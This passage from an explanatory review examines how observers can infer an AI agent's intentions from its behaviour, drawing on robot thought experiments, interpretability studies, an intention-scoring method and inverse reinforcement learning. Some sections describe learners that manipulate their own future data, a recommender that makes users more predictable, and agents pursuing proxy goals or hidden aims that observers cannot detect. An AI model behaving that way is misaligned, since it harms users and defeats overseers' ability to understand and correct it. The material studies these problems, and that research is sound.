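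They also insist that the rationality must belong to the individual animal's psychology, because evolution can make behaviour look rational in natural conditions when the animal has no reason for it. Training can do the same for a robot. Robot B's fixed route is well suited to breaking vases, but the frozen robot is no longer trying to break one. The retraining test is therefore better evidence about the purpose of the whole training process than about the finished robot's reasons. Kenton and colleagues locate the agent in that whole process.

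### Stored values and predicted consequences

After moderate training, rats press less once the food loses its value, but after extensive training they keep pressing. Adams discovered this effect, and *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* notes that many studies have replicated it.

Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, explain it with two kinds of reinforcement learning. A *model-free* learner stores one number for each action in each situation, an estimate of the reward still to come. A *model-based* learner stores what each action leads to and, when it has to choose, calculates each action's value by searching through a tree of possible futures. The model-free learner's number doesn't record which food the action leads to, so it doesn't change when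 that food becomes unpleasant, whereas a model-based search that ends in the food uses the new value immediately.

A model-free version of robot B might store 6 for the short route, −6 for the long route and 0 for staying put. Switching on the arm changes none of these values, so B takes the short route. Suppose B can learn again, and each time it stays put, it moves the stored value for that action one-tenth of the way toward the 10 points it receives. After n tries the value is 10 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ), which first exceeds 6 on the ninth try. But if B always picks the action with the highest stored value, it never stays put, and the retraining test doesn't reveal its reason for acting. A model-based B whose model includes the arm's effects can stay put on the first run.

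Daw and colleagues propose that the brain uses both tree search and stored values, and relies on whichever estimate is more certain. Tree search makes better use of limited experience, so it dominates early in training. Stored values become more reliable with practice, while each step of a search adds some error. In rats with extensive training, actions close to the food still responded to devaluation, though the evidence for this is less persuasive. Lever pressing also still responded when the rats had two actions that earned different foods. In the model, having two actions spreads experience more thinly and keeps the stored values uncertain.

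Dickinson instead attributes habits to a lack of variation. A rat that presses a lever steadily no longer experiences how pressing more or less changes what it gets, just as a robot that always takes the short route never finds out what happens if it stays put. Varying the vase, the goal and the available routes during training should therefore make the frozen test more informative, although it may also change what the robot learns to aim for.

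### Learning algorithms that exploit their own influence

A designer can learn more from the retraining test than what the reward function specifies, because training can favour outcomes that its stated objective leaves out. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies learners that can improve their performance by changing the data they will receive later. For example, a recommender can predict clicks more accurately either by modelling its users better or by making them more predictable.

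"Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift" calls an incentive for a behaviour *present* if the behaviour would improve performance, *revealed* if the learner would learn the behaviour given enough capacity and training, and *pursued* if the learner actually behaves that way. The paper then uses two very simple environments, called unit tests, to find out which learning algorithms reveal an incentive that the designer wants to keep hidden.

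In one test, the learner predicts two random numbers that each average 0, so the best immediate prediction for each is 0. But predicting above 0.5 for one number removes the randomness from the other at the next step. The learner fails the test if it makes a worse prediction now to make later ones easier.

In the other test, the learner plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. The rewards are as follows.

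| Previous move | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated | ½ | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more than cooperating at the current step, but constant defection earns −½ per step, while constant cooperation earns 0. The researchers told the learner to maximise only its immediate reward, so it passes the test if it defects.

Ordinary learners passed both tests. Many failed under population-based training, which runs several learners in parallel and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Larger populations and more frequent replacement made failure more common. Each learner's own updates still ignored future rewards, but the replacement step favoured learners that were benefiting from their own earlier cooperation.

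The policy in the prisoner's dilemma is a single adjustable number, the probability of defecting. It receives no observations, so a frozen copy cannot respond to changes in its environment, and a test on the frozen copy cannot reveal a reason for its cooperation. Krueger and colleagues removed the incentive to cooperate with "context swapping", which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that another learner gets the benefit of its cooperation. Cooperation fell to nearly the level of ordinary learners, though it still reached 20% with ten learners and selection at every step. This works as a retraining test and shows that the later benefit had been sustaining the cooperation.

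Q-learning, a standard model-free method, also failed in three of five runs without any selection between learners, cooperating 80–90% of the time in those runs. If both previous moves were equally common, defecting would earn 0 on average and cooperating −½. But a learner that usually repeats its last move mostly gets −½ for defecting and 0 for cooperating, so it credits the current move with a reward that the previous one produced. Context swapping reduced this kind of cooperation too, so a positive retraining test does not show whether the algorithm was optimising for later rewards or confusing correlation with causation.

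In a simulated news recommender, population-based training made predictions accurate sooner, but users' interests also drifted faster and further. The extra drift appeared only in learners with more than 60% accuracy, and context swapping did not prevent it. Similarly, a developer who trained many models with MONA, a method that removes incentives to prepare for later steps, could bring those incentives back by keeping the models that did best over whole tasks.

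### Evidence from inside the network

An experimenter can also change a frozen network's internal activity and see how its behaviour responds. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, did this with one of Langosco and colleagues' agents, which had trained with cheese in the top right corner of a maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes to the corner. Three measures of distance predicted the agent's destination with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always guessing the cheese.

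About halfway through the network, 11 of 128 channels tracked the position of the cheese. The researchers replaced the activity in these channels with activity recorded in other mazes. The agent's most likely move at the point where it had to choose between cheese and corner changed in 40% of cases when the cheese in the other maze was in a different place, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. Changing one of 32,768 activations was often enough to send the agent towards a location the researchers chose. Moving the real cheese worked even better, so the network must have had other ways of tracking it.

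The frozen network therefore uses the position of the cheese, even though it often goes to the corner instead. But it might approach the cheese the way the pigeon pecked at its signal for food, without representing what that achieves. The experiment identifies what guides the agent's movements, but this isn't enough to show that the agent has a reason for acting.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) provides stronger evidence that a network can represent consequences. The researchers studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets and one bad push can make the level unsolvable. The agent's training was model-free, but simple classifiers could predict from its internal activity which way it would later push a box off each square and which squares it would later step onto.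 Together these predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving, its plans became more accurate.

To check that the plans affected behaviour, Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short and a long solution. They edited the agent's activity so that it represented the short route as unused and the long route as the way to start. An edit succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route. They tried these edits on 200 levels of each type, in each of the network's three layers, and compared them with random edits of similar size.

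| What the edit changed | Layer 1: edit / random | Layer 2: edit / random | Layer 3: edit / random |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own path | 94.6% / 33.7% | 90.1% / 29.8% | 98.8% / 27.8% |
| The path of a box | 56.2% / 31.5% | 72.7% / 30.9% | 80.6% / 4.1% |

Model-free training can therefore produce an agent that plans instead of acting only from habit. The agent also changed its plans when walls appeared or disappeared during a level, which had not happened in training. This weakens the argument that a model-free agent does not know what its actions lead to and so cannot intend an outcome. Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in a different type of network and in a simple version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether ordinary agents learn to plan in ordinary environments.

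A plan can include foreseen side effects as well as intended outcomes. If the agent pushes a box aside because the box is on the shortest path, the classifiers will detect that push in the network just as they detect a push towards a target. An experimenter could tell the two apart by starting the level with the box already moved aside and checking whether the agent still plans the same path.

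## Scoring how well behaviour serves an outcome

An accident investigator may have the agent's policy but not know its reward function. *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty* (Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues, 2023) proposes a score for this situation. The score compares how likely the agent's policy made the accident with how likely other policies could have made it.

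### Agency and the intention quotient

The method uses a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard mathematical description of a reinforcement learning problem. An MDP lists the possible states of the world, the available actions, and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. It usually includes rewards too, but this method doesn't need them. The event under investigation, such as a collision, is a set of states. A probabilistic model checker, which is a program that calculates exact probabilities in such models, finds three numbers for each state s:

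- P_max(s), the highest probability of reaching the event under any allowed policy
- P_min(s), the lowest probability of reaching it under any allowed policy
- P_π(s), the probability of reaching it under the agent's own policy π

The *scope of agency* is the difference that the agent could make, and the *intention quotient* is where its policy falls within that range:

σ(s) = P_max(s) − P_min(s)

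ρ(s) = (P_π(s) − P_min(s)) / (P_max(s) − P_min(s))

A quotient of 1 means the agent made the event as likely as it could, and 0 means it made the event as unlikely as it could. An agent that understood its environment perfectly and aimed only at the event would always score 1. Cano Córdoba and colleagues also accept somewhat lower scores as evidence of intention, because real agents have imprecise sensors, limited computing power and inaccurate models of other agents.

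The analyst's choice of which policies to allow affects the score, much as the reference set affects the guarantee test. In their driving study, Cano Córdoba and colleagues left out cars that stop when no pedestrian is near, because comparing a driver with a car that hardly moves would be unfair.

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a car passes through two states on its way to hitting a pedestrian.

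| State | P_min | P_max | P_π | Agency | Quotient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry road, pedestrian in view | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Sliding on ice | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

On the ice the car does almost everything it can to avoid the pedestrian, but by then it can hardly change what happens. For a sequence of states, Cano Córdoba and colleagues therefore weight each quotient by the agency in that state:

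ρ(sequence) = Σ σ(s)ρ(s) / Σ σ(s)

This gives (0.80 × 0.75 + 0.10 × 0.10) / 0.90 = 0.68. An unweighted average would be 0.43, because braking on the ice would count as much as the earlier choice on the dry road. The agency of the whole sequence is the plain average of 0.80 and 0.10, which is 0.45.

The verdict depends on three thresholds. In the driving study, if the average agency was at least 0.5, a quotient of at least 0.75 counted as evidence of intentional behaviour, and a quotient of 0.25 or less counted as evidence of non-intentional behaviour. In all other cases the evidence was insufficient, so the car in the example would get no verdict.

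*Intention-aware policy graphs* (2024) uses a simpler score that leaves out the best and worst policies. An analyst records an agent's behaviour, guesses what the agent might want, and measures its intention as the probability that it will go on to achieve that outcome. The analyst ignores probabilities below a "commitment threshold". This score needs only observations of the agent, but it would give the car on the ice 0.81 for the collision, even though the car could hardly have prevented it.

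### Adding nearby scenarios

When the evidence is insufficient, Cano Córdoba and colleagues add counterfactual scenarios, which are sequences of states close to what actually happened. They describe three ways to find them:

1. An expert proposes changes, such as making the pedestrian visible earlier.
2. The expert chooses which features of the situation may vary and by how much, and a computer generates the variations.
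3. A computer looks for sequences in which every state is within a set distance of the corresponding original state. This takes the least expertise, but the distances can be expensive to calculate and hard to interpret.

In both automatic methods, each new sequence must be possible in the model and still end in the event, but it doesn't have to be what the agent would have done. At each state in the sequence, the model checker calculates how likely the event would be if the agent's policy took over from there, so the same sequence can test several agents. The analyst averages the results with those for the original sequence, and keeps adding sequences until there is a verdict or they reach a set limit.

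### The traffic collision study

In the study, a car hits a pedestrian at a crosswalk. A parked truck blocks the car's view, and part of the road is slippery. The car can brake, accelerate or coast, and its top speed is 5 metres per second. The pedestrian moves partly at random but tends to use the crosswalk and avoid the car. The model has about 120,000 states.

Cano Córdoba's 2025 thesis, *Towards Responsible AI*, describes the design of the three drivers. The first heads for the end of the street but hits the pedestrian if it gets the chance. The second is reckless and ignores the pedestrian's position, and the third is cautious.

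For the original collision, the first driver had a quotient of 0.73, but an agency of 0.18, which was too low for a verdict. The researchers then varied where the slippery stretch began and ended, how slippery it was, how readily the pedestrian stepped in front of the car, and whether the truck was there, adding scenarios five at a time. With 20 added, the quotient averaged 0.84 and the agency 0.50 over five runs, which was enough for a verdict of intentional behaviour. The calculation took about five minutes.

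The researchers then compared all three drivers.

| Driver | Scenarios, including the original | Quotient | Agency | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hits the pedestrian if it can | 21 | 0.86 | 0.52 | intentional |
| Ignores the pedestrian | 100 (the limit) | 0.53 | 0.64 | insufficient evidence |
| Cautious | 26 | 0.14 | 0.50 | non-intentional |

The three drivers were almost impossible to tell apart in the original collision, but a single scenario with high agency was enough to distinguish them clearly. Agency was generally highest when there was little ice and the truck was gone.

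The verdicts fit how the researchers designed the drivers, but the demonstration covers only one street, and none of the drivers was a trained neural network. The thesis calls the thresholds "reasonable arbitrary choices" and notes that a fuller validation would compare the scores with people's judgements of the drivers. The definition of a collision, as printed in both versions, covers any state in which the car and the pedestrian are within 5 metres of each other along the road *or* across it. That would include many harmless situations, so "or" is probably a mistake for "and".

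### What the thesis changes

The thesis keeps the same formulas but corrects the account of how to generate scenarios. The 2023 paper gave the car's position and speed as examples of features to vary, although its study varied the road, the truck and the pedestrian's boldness. The thesis keeps the movements of the car and the pedestrian fixed and varies only background conditions like those in the study.

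The thesis also gives three reasons why an agent that aims at an event might not follow the best policy for reaching it. Its training may have ended too early, it may have other goals, or it may have trained in an environment that differs from the analyst's model. The thesis calls an agent committed to an event if, from some point on, its quotient stays high except when the event has become almost impossible or almost certain.

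Another addition is a proof that an agent's score for avoiding an event is 1 minus its score for reaching it. The first driver scores 0.86 for hitting the pedestrian, so its score for avoiding the pedestrian is 0.14.

The thesis acknowledges that the score does not account for the agent's beliefs. Suppose a car misreads 30 speed limit signs as 80. It speeds up in slow zones, so it may show evidence of intentional speeding there, even though it is trying to drive at the limit. The thesis defends this result by arguing that the car's behaviour is "functionally equivalent" to intentional speeding. That may be good enough for holding a manufacturer to account, but it does not identify the car's reason for speeding.

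According to the thesis, negligence and recklessness can show up as intermediate quotients, like the second driver's 0.53. This can't be true in general, because a driver that ignores the pedestrian gets whatever score its route happens to produce, and on another street that score could be close to 0 or 1.

### Four robots with the same score

An agent that is indifferent to an outcome can still score 1, as the vase example shows. Robots A, B, C and D have different aims, but all take the short route, which is certain to break the vase. Taking the long route or staying put is certain not to break it. For all four robots, then, P_max = 1, P_min = 0 and P_π = 1, so the agency and the quotient are both 1.

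Only B and C intended to break the vase, but the verdict for all four is intentional behaviour. The analyst would not look for further scenarios, because the evidence already passes both thresholds. The quotient measures how well a policy serves an event, and the best route to the goal is also a perfect way to break the vase, whether or not the robot wants it broken. The formula doesn't include rewards, so it gives the same score to robots that follow the same policy in the same room.

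The CoinRun agents that Ward and colleagues discuss are a real example. On ordinary levels, the agent that ran to the end wherever the coin was would score about as high for collecting the coin as the agent that sought it. Moving the coin lowers the first agent's score, but not to 0. Armstrong and colleagues measured a 59% collection rate, which would give a quotient of about 0.59 if the best policy almost always got the coin and the worst almost never did. That is close to the reckless driver's quotient.

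A more elaborate score has the same problem. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) measure how much better they can predict an agent's choices by assuming it pursues a given goal than by assuming it chooses at random. Success at an easy goal counts for less, because more policies would achieve it. In one of their experiments, an agent crossed a grid to reach a target area, and the optimal policy's score for that goal fell as they made the area larger.

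In the vase room, this adjustment makes matters worse. One of the three options breaks the vase, so all four robots score log 3 ≈ 1.10 for breaking it. Two options reach the goal, so if we ignore the number of moves, the robots score only log 1.5 ≈ 0.41 for reaching it. Robot A therefore looks more strongly directed at breaking the vase than at reaching the goal, even though reaching the goal is its only aim. MacDermott and colleagues recognise that their score may not separate true goals from others that predict the same behaviour, and suggest that studying the agent under interventions might help.

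### Scenarios that separate the robots

To tell the robots apart, an analyst has to change the room so that breaking the vase is no longer a by-product of the best route. The table gives each robot's quotient for breaking the vase in the original room and in three altered ones, assuming that the robot understands the change and still picks its best option.

| Robot | Original room | Vase moved to the long route | Robot carried to the goal anyway | Long route's penalty cut from 6 to 4.5 |
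|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (goal worth 10) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B (broken vase worth 10) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C (each worth 5) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| D (goal worth 10, broken vase −1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Either of the first two changes separates B and C from A and D. The shorter detour identifies only D.

The two successful changes would not always agree. Suppose reaching the goal is worth 5 points to a robot and breaking a vase is worth 3. In the original room, the goal alone is enough to make the robot take the short route, and the guarantee test counts only the goal as intended. If the vase is on the long route, the robot earns 2 points by going that way and 1 by taking the short route, so it breaks the vase, and its behaviour scores 1 for that outcome. If a machine will carry the robot to the goal anyway, the robot stays put and its behaviour scores 0. Moving the vase shows that the robot will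 choose a route in order to break it, but not that it took the short route for that reason.

Guaranteeing that the vase breaks doesn't help here, because it would then break under every policy, so the agency would be 0 and calculating the quotient would require dividing by 0. The guarantee test involves removing the agent's influence over the outcome and observing what it does, but the intention quotient can only be calculated where the agent has some influence.

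The automatic method in the thesis would also miss the most useful scenario. It keeps the robot's movements fixed and requires the sequence to end with a broken vase. If the vase is on the long route, the robot doesn't break it by taking the short route, so the method discards that scenario. An expert would have to add it by hand.

Averaging across scenarios can then hide what the scenario shows. Robot A keeps its score of 1 if 20 extra scenarios change only the lighting, but its average falls to 1/21, or about 0.05, if all 20 put the vase on the long route. The verdict depends on which scenarios are included, so the analyst should look at them separately.

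Judson, Elacqua and colleagues (2023), in *'Put the Car on the Stand'*, do this for a crash between two cars. A self-driving car sees another car signalling a right turn and enters an intersection without having the right of way. The other car goes straight on, and they collide. The self-driving car may have reasonably trusted the signal, been too impatient to care, or been looking for a chance to crash. Two questions are enough to tell these apart:

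| Car | Could a different signal have made it stay put? | Would it have waited if it had arrived first and the other car was not signalling a turn? |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable | yes | no |
| Impatient | no | no |
| Looking for a crash | no | yes, to lure the other car into its path |

Their tool translates the car's program into logic and can prove an answer for every scenario in a family instead of testing a sample, but the investigator still has to think of the right questions.

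If the agent has a value function, such as the critic in the CoinRun agents, an analyst may not need to change the agent's route. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* suggests a test of an agent's aim "based on disappointment". For instance, an analyst could let each robot take the short route but make the vase survive. An accurate value function would then fall by 10 for B and by 5 for C, stay the same for A, and rise by 1 for D.

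### When the score is useful

When agency is high, a low quotient is more informative than a high one. If robot A could easily have broken the vase but left it alone, it was probably not trying to break it. The cautious driver's 0.14 is evidence of this kind. An investigator can get this result without knowing the reward function, but would first have to translate a neural network's policy into the terms of the MDP.

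The inference fails if the agent is incompetent or mistaken. Suppose someone moves the vase to the long route and robot B doesn't notice. B still takes the short route intending to break the vase, but scores 0. A low score also doesn't show that the agent is indifferent to the event. A robot that values the goal at 10 and a broken vase at 1 would leave a vase on the long route alone, because the detour would lose more value than breaking the vase would add.

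Low agency does not rule out intention either. The plane owner whose bomb has only a 1.5% chance of going off may have chosen the best available way to collect the insurance, which would give a quotient of 1. But the agency would be at most 0.015, below the threshold of 0.5, and adding scenarios with equally unreliable bombs would never produce a verdict.

A high score can still show that an agent did not prioritise avoiding the event. All four robots, even D, score 0 for keeping the vase intact, so a designer who wants to protect vases has a reason to change any of them.

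## What observed behaviour cannot establish

Robots A, B, C and D follow the same policy in the same room, so any score based on that policy alone would be the same for all four. How much an observer can infer about an agent's aims from its behaviour depends on what the observer can assume about its competence and beliefs.

### Many reward functions for one policy

Suppose that reaching the goal is worth g points to a robot and a broken vase is worth v. The short route is then worth g + v − 4, the long route g − 6 and staying put 0. The short route is at least as good as the other options whenever

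v ≥ −2 and g + v ≥ 4

All four robots satisfy these conditions, and so do infinitely many others. One of them loses 3 points by reaching the goal but gains 8 from a broken vase, so it goes to the goal, despite the penalty, in order to break the vase.

Inverse reinforcement learning is the task of inferring a reward function from behaviour. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) described the set of all reward functions for which a given policy is optimal, and identified its size as a key difficulty. The set always includes a reward of zero for everything, because every policy is optimal under that reward. To choose among the rest, they suggested preferring reward functions that make the observed policy much better than the alternatives. In the vase room, the short route beats the next-best option by 6 points for B and C, but by only 2 for A and 1 for D.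 An observer using this rule would therefore favour B's or C's reward function over A's or D's, even if the agent being watched was A.

Some differences between reward functions don't matter. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, showed that a designer can add a bonus of the following form to every step without changing which policies are optimal:

γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

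Here γ is the discount factor and Φ is any function that gives each state a number. Suppose rewards are not discounted, and Φ is 3 while the vase is broken and 0 otherwise, including after the run has ended. The robot gains 3 points when the vase breaks and loses them when the run ends. The total for each route is therefore the same as before, and the guarantee test gives the same result with or without the bonus. Someone who noticed only the gain would wrongly think that the designer had rewarded breakage.

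If the environment is known and fixed, many more changes to the reward function leave the optimal policies unchanged. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) describe these changes exactly in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. We can give each state any value, then choose rewards so that the optimal actions achieve those values and all other actions fall short by any amount. An observer of optimal behaviour therefore learns which option the agent prefers, but not by how much.

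An agent that sometimes makes mistakes can reveal more. In a common model called Boltzmann rationality, the agent chooses each option with probability proportional to exp(β × value), where β measures how reliably it picks the best one. With β = 1, robot A would take the short route 87.9% of the time, take the long route 11.9% of the time and stay put 0.2% of the time. Robot B would almost never take the long route, which is its worst option. An observer could therefore tell A from B by their mistakes, but only if those mistakes follow the formula, and Skalse and colleagues note that people's choices rarely do.

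One important ambiguity remains even with this kind of agent. Suppose a robot loses 1 point for pushing a box past the vase, and the push breaks the vase half the time. One robot earns 10 points for pushing the box, whatever happens to the vase. Another earns 20 if the vase breaks and nothing if it survives. Both robots average 9 points for pushing and get 0 for staying put, so they behave identically and even make mistakes equally often.

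Now suppose an arm breaks the vase in exactly those runs where pushing would have broken it. Staying put becomes worth 10 points to the second robot but still nothing to the first. Only the second robot intended to break the vase, and no amount of watching the robots without the arm would have shown this.

This ambiguity is harmless if a designer only wants to copy the agent in the same environment, since any reward function that fits the agent's behaviour is good enough. But the guarantee test changes the environment. Skalse and colleagues prove that when an action's effects change, a reward function that fitted the old behaviour can give that action any average reward. The proof assumes that rewards can depend on the state an action leads to, as they do with a broken vase.

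Observing the agent in more environments helps tell A, B and C apart. If the experimenter moves the vase to the long route and gradually lengthens that route, B keeps taking it until the penalty reaches 10 points and C until it reaches 9, while A never takes it. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) cites a more general result by Amin and Singh, that seeing an agent's optimal policies under every possible set of dynamics determines its reward function except for harmless differences such as scale. But this works only if the agent understands each change and chooses well every time.

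### Goals and errors

Armstrong and Mindermann drop the assumption that the agent chooses well. They were writing about people, but the formal argument applies to any agent. They describe an agent by a reward function and a planner, the process that turns the reward function into a policy, including any mistakes. They assume the observer already knows the whole policy, so watching for longer would add nothing.

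Any reward function fits an observed policy if it is paired with the right planner, such as one that produces that policy whatever the reward is. Robot B's behaviour, for example, has at least four explanations.

| Planner | Reward function | B's attitude to the broken vase |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the best option | 10 for a broken vase, minus the route's penalty | wanted it |
| Picks the worst option | the same, with every sign reversed | wanted to avoid it |
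| Follows B's policy whatever the reward | 0 for everything | indifferent |
| Picks the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for each action in B's policy, 0 for any other | indifferent |

All four explanations also predict that B will stay put when the arm guarantees a broken vase, because B's complete policy includes its response to the arm. An experimenter who runs the guarantee test will therefore find that B behaviourally intended to break the vase, even if B was trying to save it but planned very badly. The theorem that equates behavioural with subjective intention excludes this case by assuming that the agent is robustly optimal.

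A natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates the planner and the reward function, and argue that this doesn't help:

1. Running a planner on its reward function produces the policy, so no explanation can be much shorter than the policy itself.
2. The last two explanations in the table need only the policy and a few extra lines of code, so they are close to the minimum. Reversing the signs of a planner and its reward function also takes little code, so the first two explanations are about equally simple.
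3. An explanation that people would find reasonable contains more information than the policy. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full explanation has to specify the size of this bias, and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

The first two steps hold for any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly. The third is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with informal arguments. They also show that accounting for the program's running time does not solve the problem.

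The third step is less convincing for a trained robot, whose goal may be simple. Its designer also knows that training strengthens behaviour that earns reward, so a planner that always picks the worst option is very unlikely. But this knowledge comes from how the robot was trained rather than from its policy, and it does not establish the robot's goal, as the CoinRun agents that ran past the coin show.

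Because people often agree when they judge one another's goals and mistakes, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They call these "normative assumptions" and suggest looking for the smallest set that would be enough to infer goals from behaviour.

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried adding a few such assumptions in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. In their example, a student starts writing a paper a month early, expecting to finish in two weeks, but misses the deadline. The student probably underestimated the work. An observer who assumes instead that people overvalue immediate rewards might infer that the student enjoys writing late into the night.

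The researchers first assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. This is not enough, because a person who always picks the best option behaves the same as one with the opposite goals who always picks the worst. They therefore also assumed either that the person plans fairly well or that the observer already knows the person's goals in some of the tasks. In the second case, they trained a neural network to imitate the person's planning on the tasks with known goals, then searched for the goals that would make the network reproduce the person's behaviour on the other tasks.

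The tests used simulated agents with known biases, such as short-sightedness and overconfidence, moving around a grid. Learning the bias could work better than assuming the wrong one. But the neural network was a poor substitute for an exact planner, and using it reduced accuracy by more than learning the bias improved it. Better networks might reverse that result, but they would not remove the need for the assumptions.

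*Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (2023) assumes instead that agents choose badly because their computation is limited, and it estimates that limit along with their goals. A robot that ignores a distant goal may not value it, or may not plan far enough ahead to find it. Observing how the robot handles nearer goals could help show which explanation is correct.

Knowing the form of an agent's bias is not always enough to infer its rewards from its behaviour. Many people would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30 days, but when the thirtieth day arrives some of them take the $100. Standard exponential discounting, which multiplies the value of a reward by the same factor for each day of delay, cannot produce this reversal. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) proves that the behaviour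 of agents who discount in other ways does not contain enough information about their rewards to identify the policy that would be best for them.

An agent's behaviour may not reveal its goal if its beliefs are unknown, even if it plans perfectly. In a poker hand that Armstrong and Mindermann describe, a player has a full house and will lose only if her opponent has four tens. Four tens are unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. She calls instead of folding. She may want to win money and have judged from the cards that her hand is better. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that his hand is better. These goals are opposites, but calling is rational under either one, given the belief that goes with it.

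### Known goals and unknown beliefs

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) examines how far an observer could predict what an agent would do in a new environment if the observer knew what the agent wants and that it chooses perfectly given its beliefs. The paper assumes that the agent is "grounded", meaning that it correctly predicts the effects of each of its decisions in the environment where the observer has seen it act.

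In their main example, an AI system chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1, to maximise the number of patients who recover. Recovery also depends on blood pressure, which is either 0 or 1. There are five equally common types of patient, which neither the AI nor the observer can tell apart. The AI will now treat patients who take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at 1. The table shows the results under two world models the AI might have learned. Each entry shows whether the patient recovers with treatment 0 and with treatment 1.

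| Patient type | Usual blood pressure | Without the drug, both models | With the drug, first model | With the drug, second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | no / yes | no / yes | no / yes |
| 2 | 0 | no / yes | no / no | yes / no |
| 3 | 0 | yes / no | no / yes | yes / no |
| 4 | 1 | yes / yes | yes / yes | yes / yes |
| 5 | 0 | no / no | no / yes | yes / no |
| Recovery rate | | 0.4 / 0.6 | 0.2 / 0.8 | 0.8 / 0.4 |

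Without the drug, the models make identical predictions, and the AI prefers treatment 1 under both. With the drug, it prefers treatment 1 under the first model and treatment 0 under the second. The predictions still match for types 1 and 4, whose blood pressure is 1 anyway, but differ for the other three types, because nobody has seen how those patients respond when their blood pressure is 1.

An observer can still sometimes rule a decision out. Treatment 1 cures 40% of all patients through types 1 and 4 alone, so with the drug its recovery rate must be between 0.4 and 1. By the same reasoning, treatment 0's rate must be between 0.2 and 0.8. These ranges overlap, so either treatment could be the better one. In general, the observer can rule out a decision d\* if the worst possible result of some other decision d is better than the best possible result of d\*. When the AI knows nothing about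 the individual patient, this means

P(recovers and blood pressure is 1, under d) > P(recovers and blood pressure is 1, under d\*) + P(blood pressure is not 1, under d\*)

If 90% of patients already had a blood pressure of 1, and the patients cured within that group made up 70% of all patients under treatment 1 and 20% under treatment 0, the observer could rule out treatment 0, because 0.7 is more than 0.2 + 0.1. Bellot and colleagues prove that the condition is exact, meaning that whenever it fails, the AI would choose d\* under some model consistent with everything the observer has seen. They also show that if the AI knows that something about blood pressure has changed but not what, the observer can't rule out any decision.

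The same gap affects the guarantee test. Suppose someone locks the long route in the vase room, so a robot can only take the short route or stay put. Whenever it takes the short route, it reaches the goal, breaks the vase and receives 10 points. The observer knows that the robot wants only the points. The broken vase is incidental if the robot believes the points come from reaching the goal, but a means if it believes they come from breaking the vase. Both beliefs are consistent with what happens when it takes the short route and when it stays put, so its ordinary behaviour cannot show which one it holds. With the arm on, the robot would still set out if it held the first belief, but would stay put if it held the second.

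Economists have studied similar problems for decades. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that choices do not identify a person's discount factor, rewards and beliefs without further restrictions. Knowing the rewards helps to identify the beliefs, as when a player serving in a game earns 1 for winning and 0 for losing. Economists often assume "rational expectations", meaning that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. Grounding is a similar assumption, but it covers only the environment where the observer has seen the agent act.

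If the AI's goal differs from the one the observer has in mind, the observer can rule out even less. In a variation on the medical example, the AI has learned its own measure of health, and a patient who recovers by the observer's measure has at least a 90% chance of being healthy by the AI's. The observer can still bound how strongly the AI prefers one treatment to the other, but the bounds are wider. If nothing links the two measures, the observer learns nothing about the AI's preferences.

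Bellot and colleagues also ask whether behaviour reveals what an AI believes about the fairness of its decisions. They compare people's results with those the AI thinks the same people would have had in a different group, such as another gender. If 70% of a group do well, the AI might believe that anywhere from 0% to 100% of them would have done well in the other group. This range always includes the actual figure, so the AI's behaviour can never prove that it considers its decisions unfair. Its behaviour also cannot show that it considers them nearly fair. The paper describes an AI that believes there is no difference as one that "intends" to be fair, but a belief about its decisions need not be a reason for making them.

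An AI's observed behaviour places some limits on how much harm it could believe it causes. The paper defines a treatment as harming a patient who would have done better with the alternative. Without the second drug, treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and treatment 0 cures 40%. Given only these rates, the AI could believe that giving everyone treatment 1 harms nobody, because everyone treatment 0 cures would also recover with treatment 1. It could also believe that this harms 40% of patients, because the treatments cure entirely different people.

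### What a policy reveals about an agent's world model

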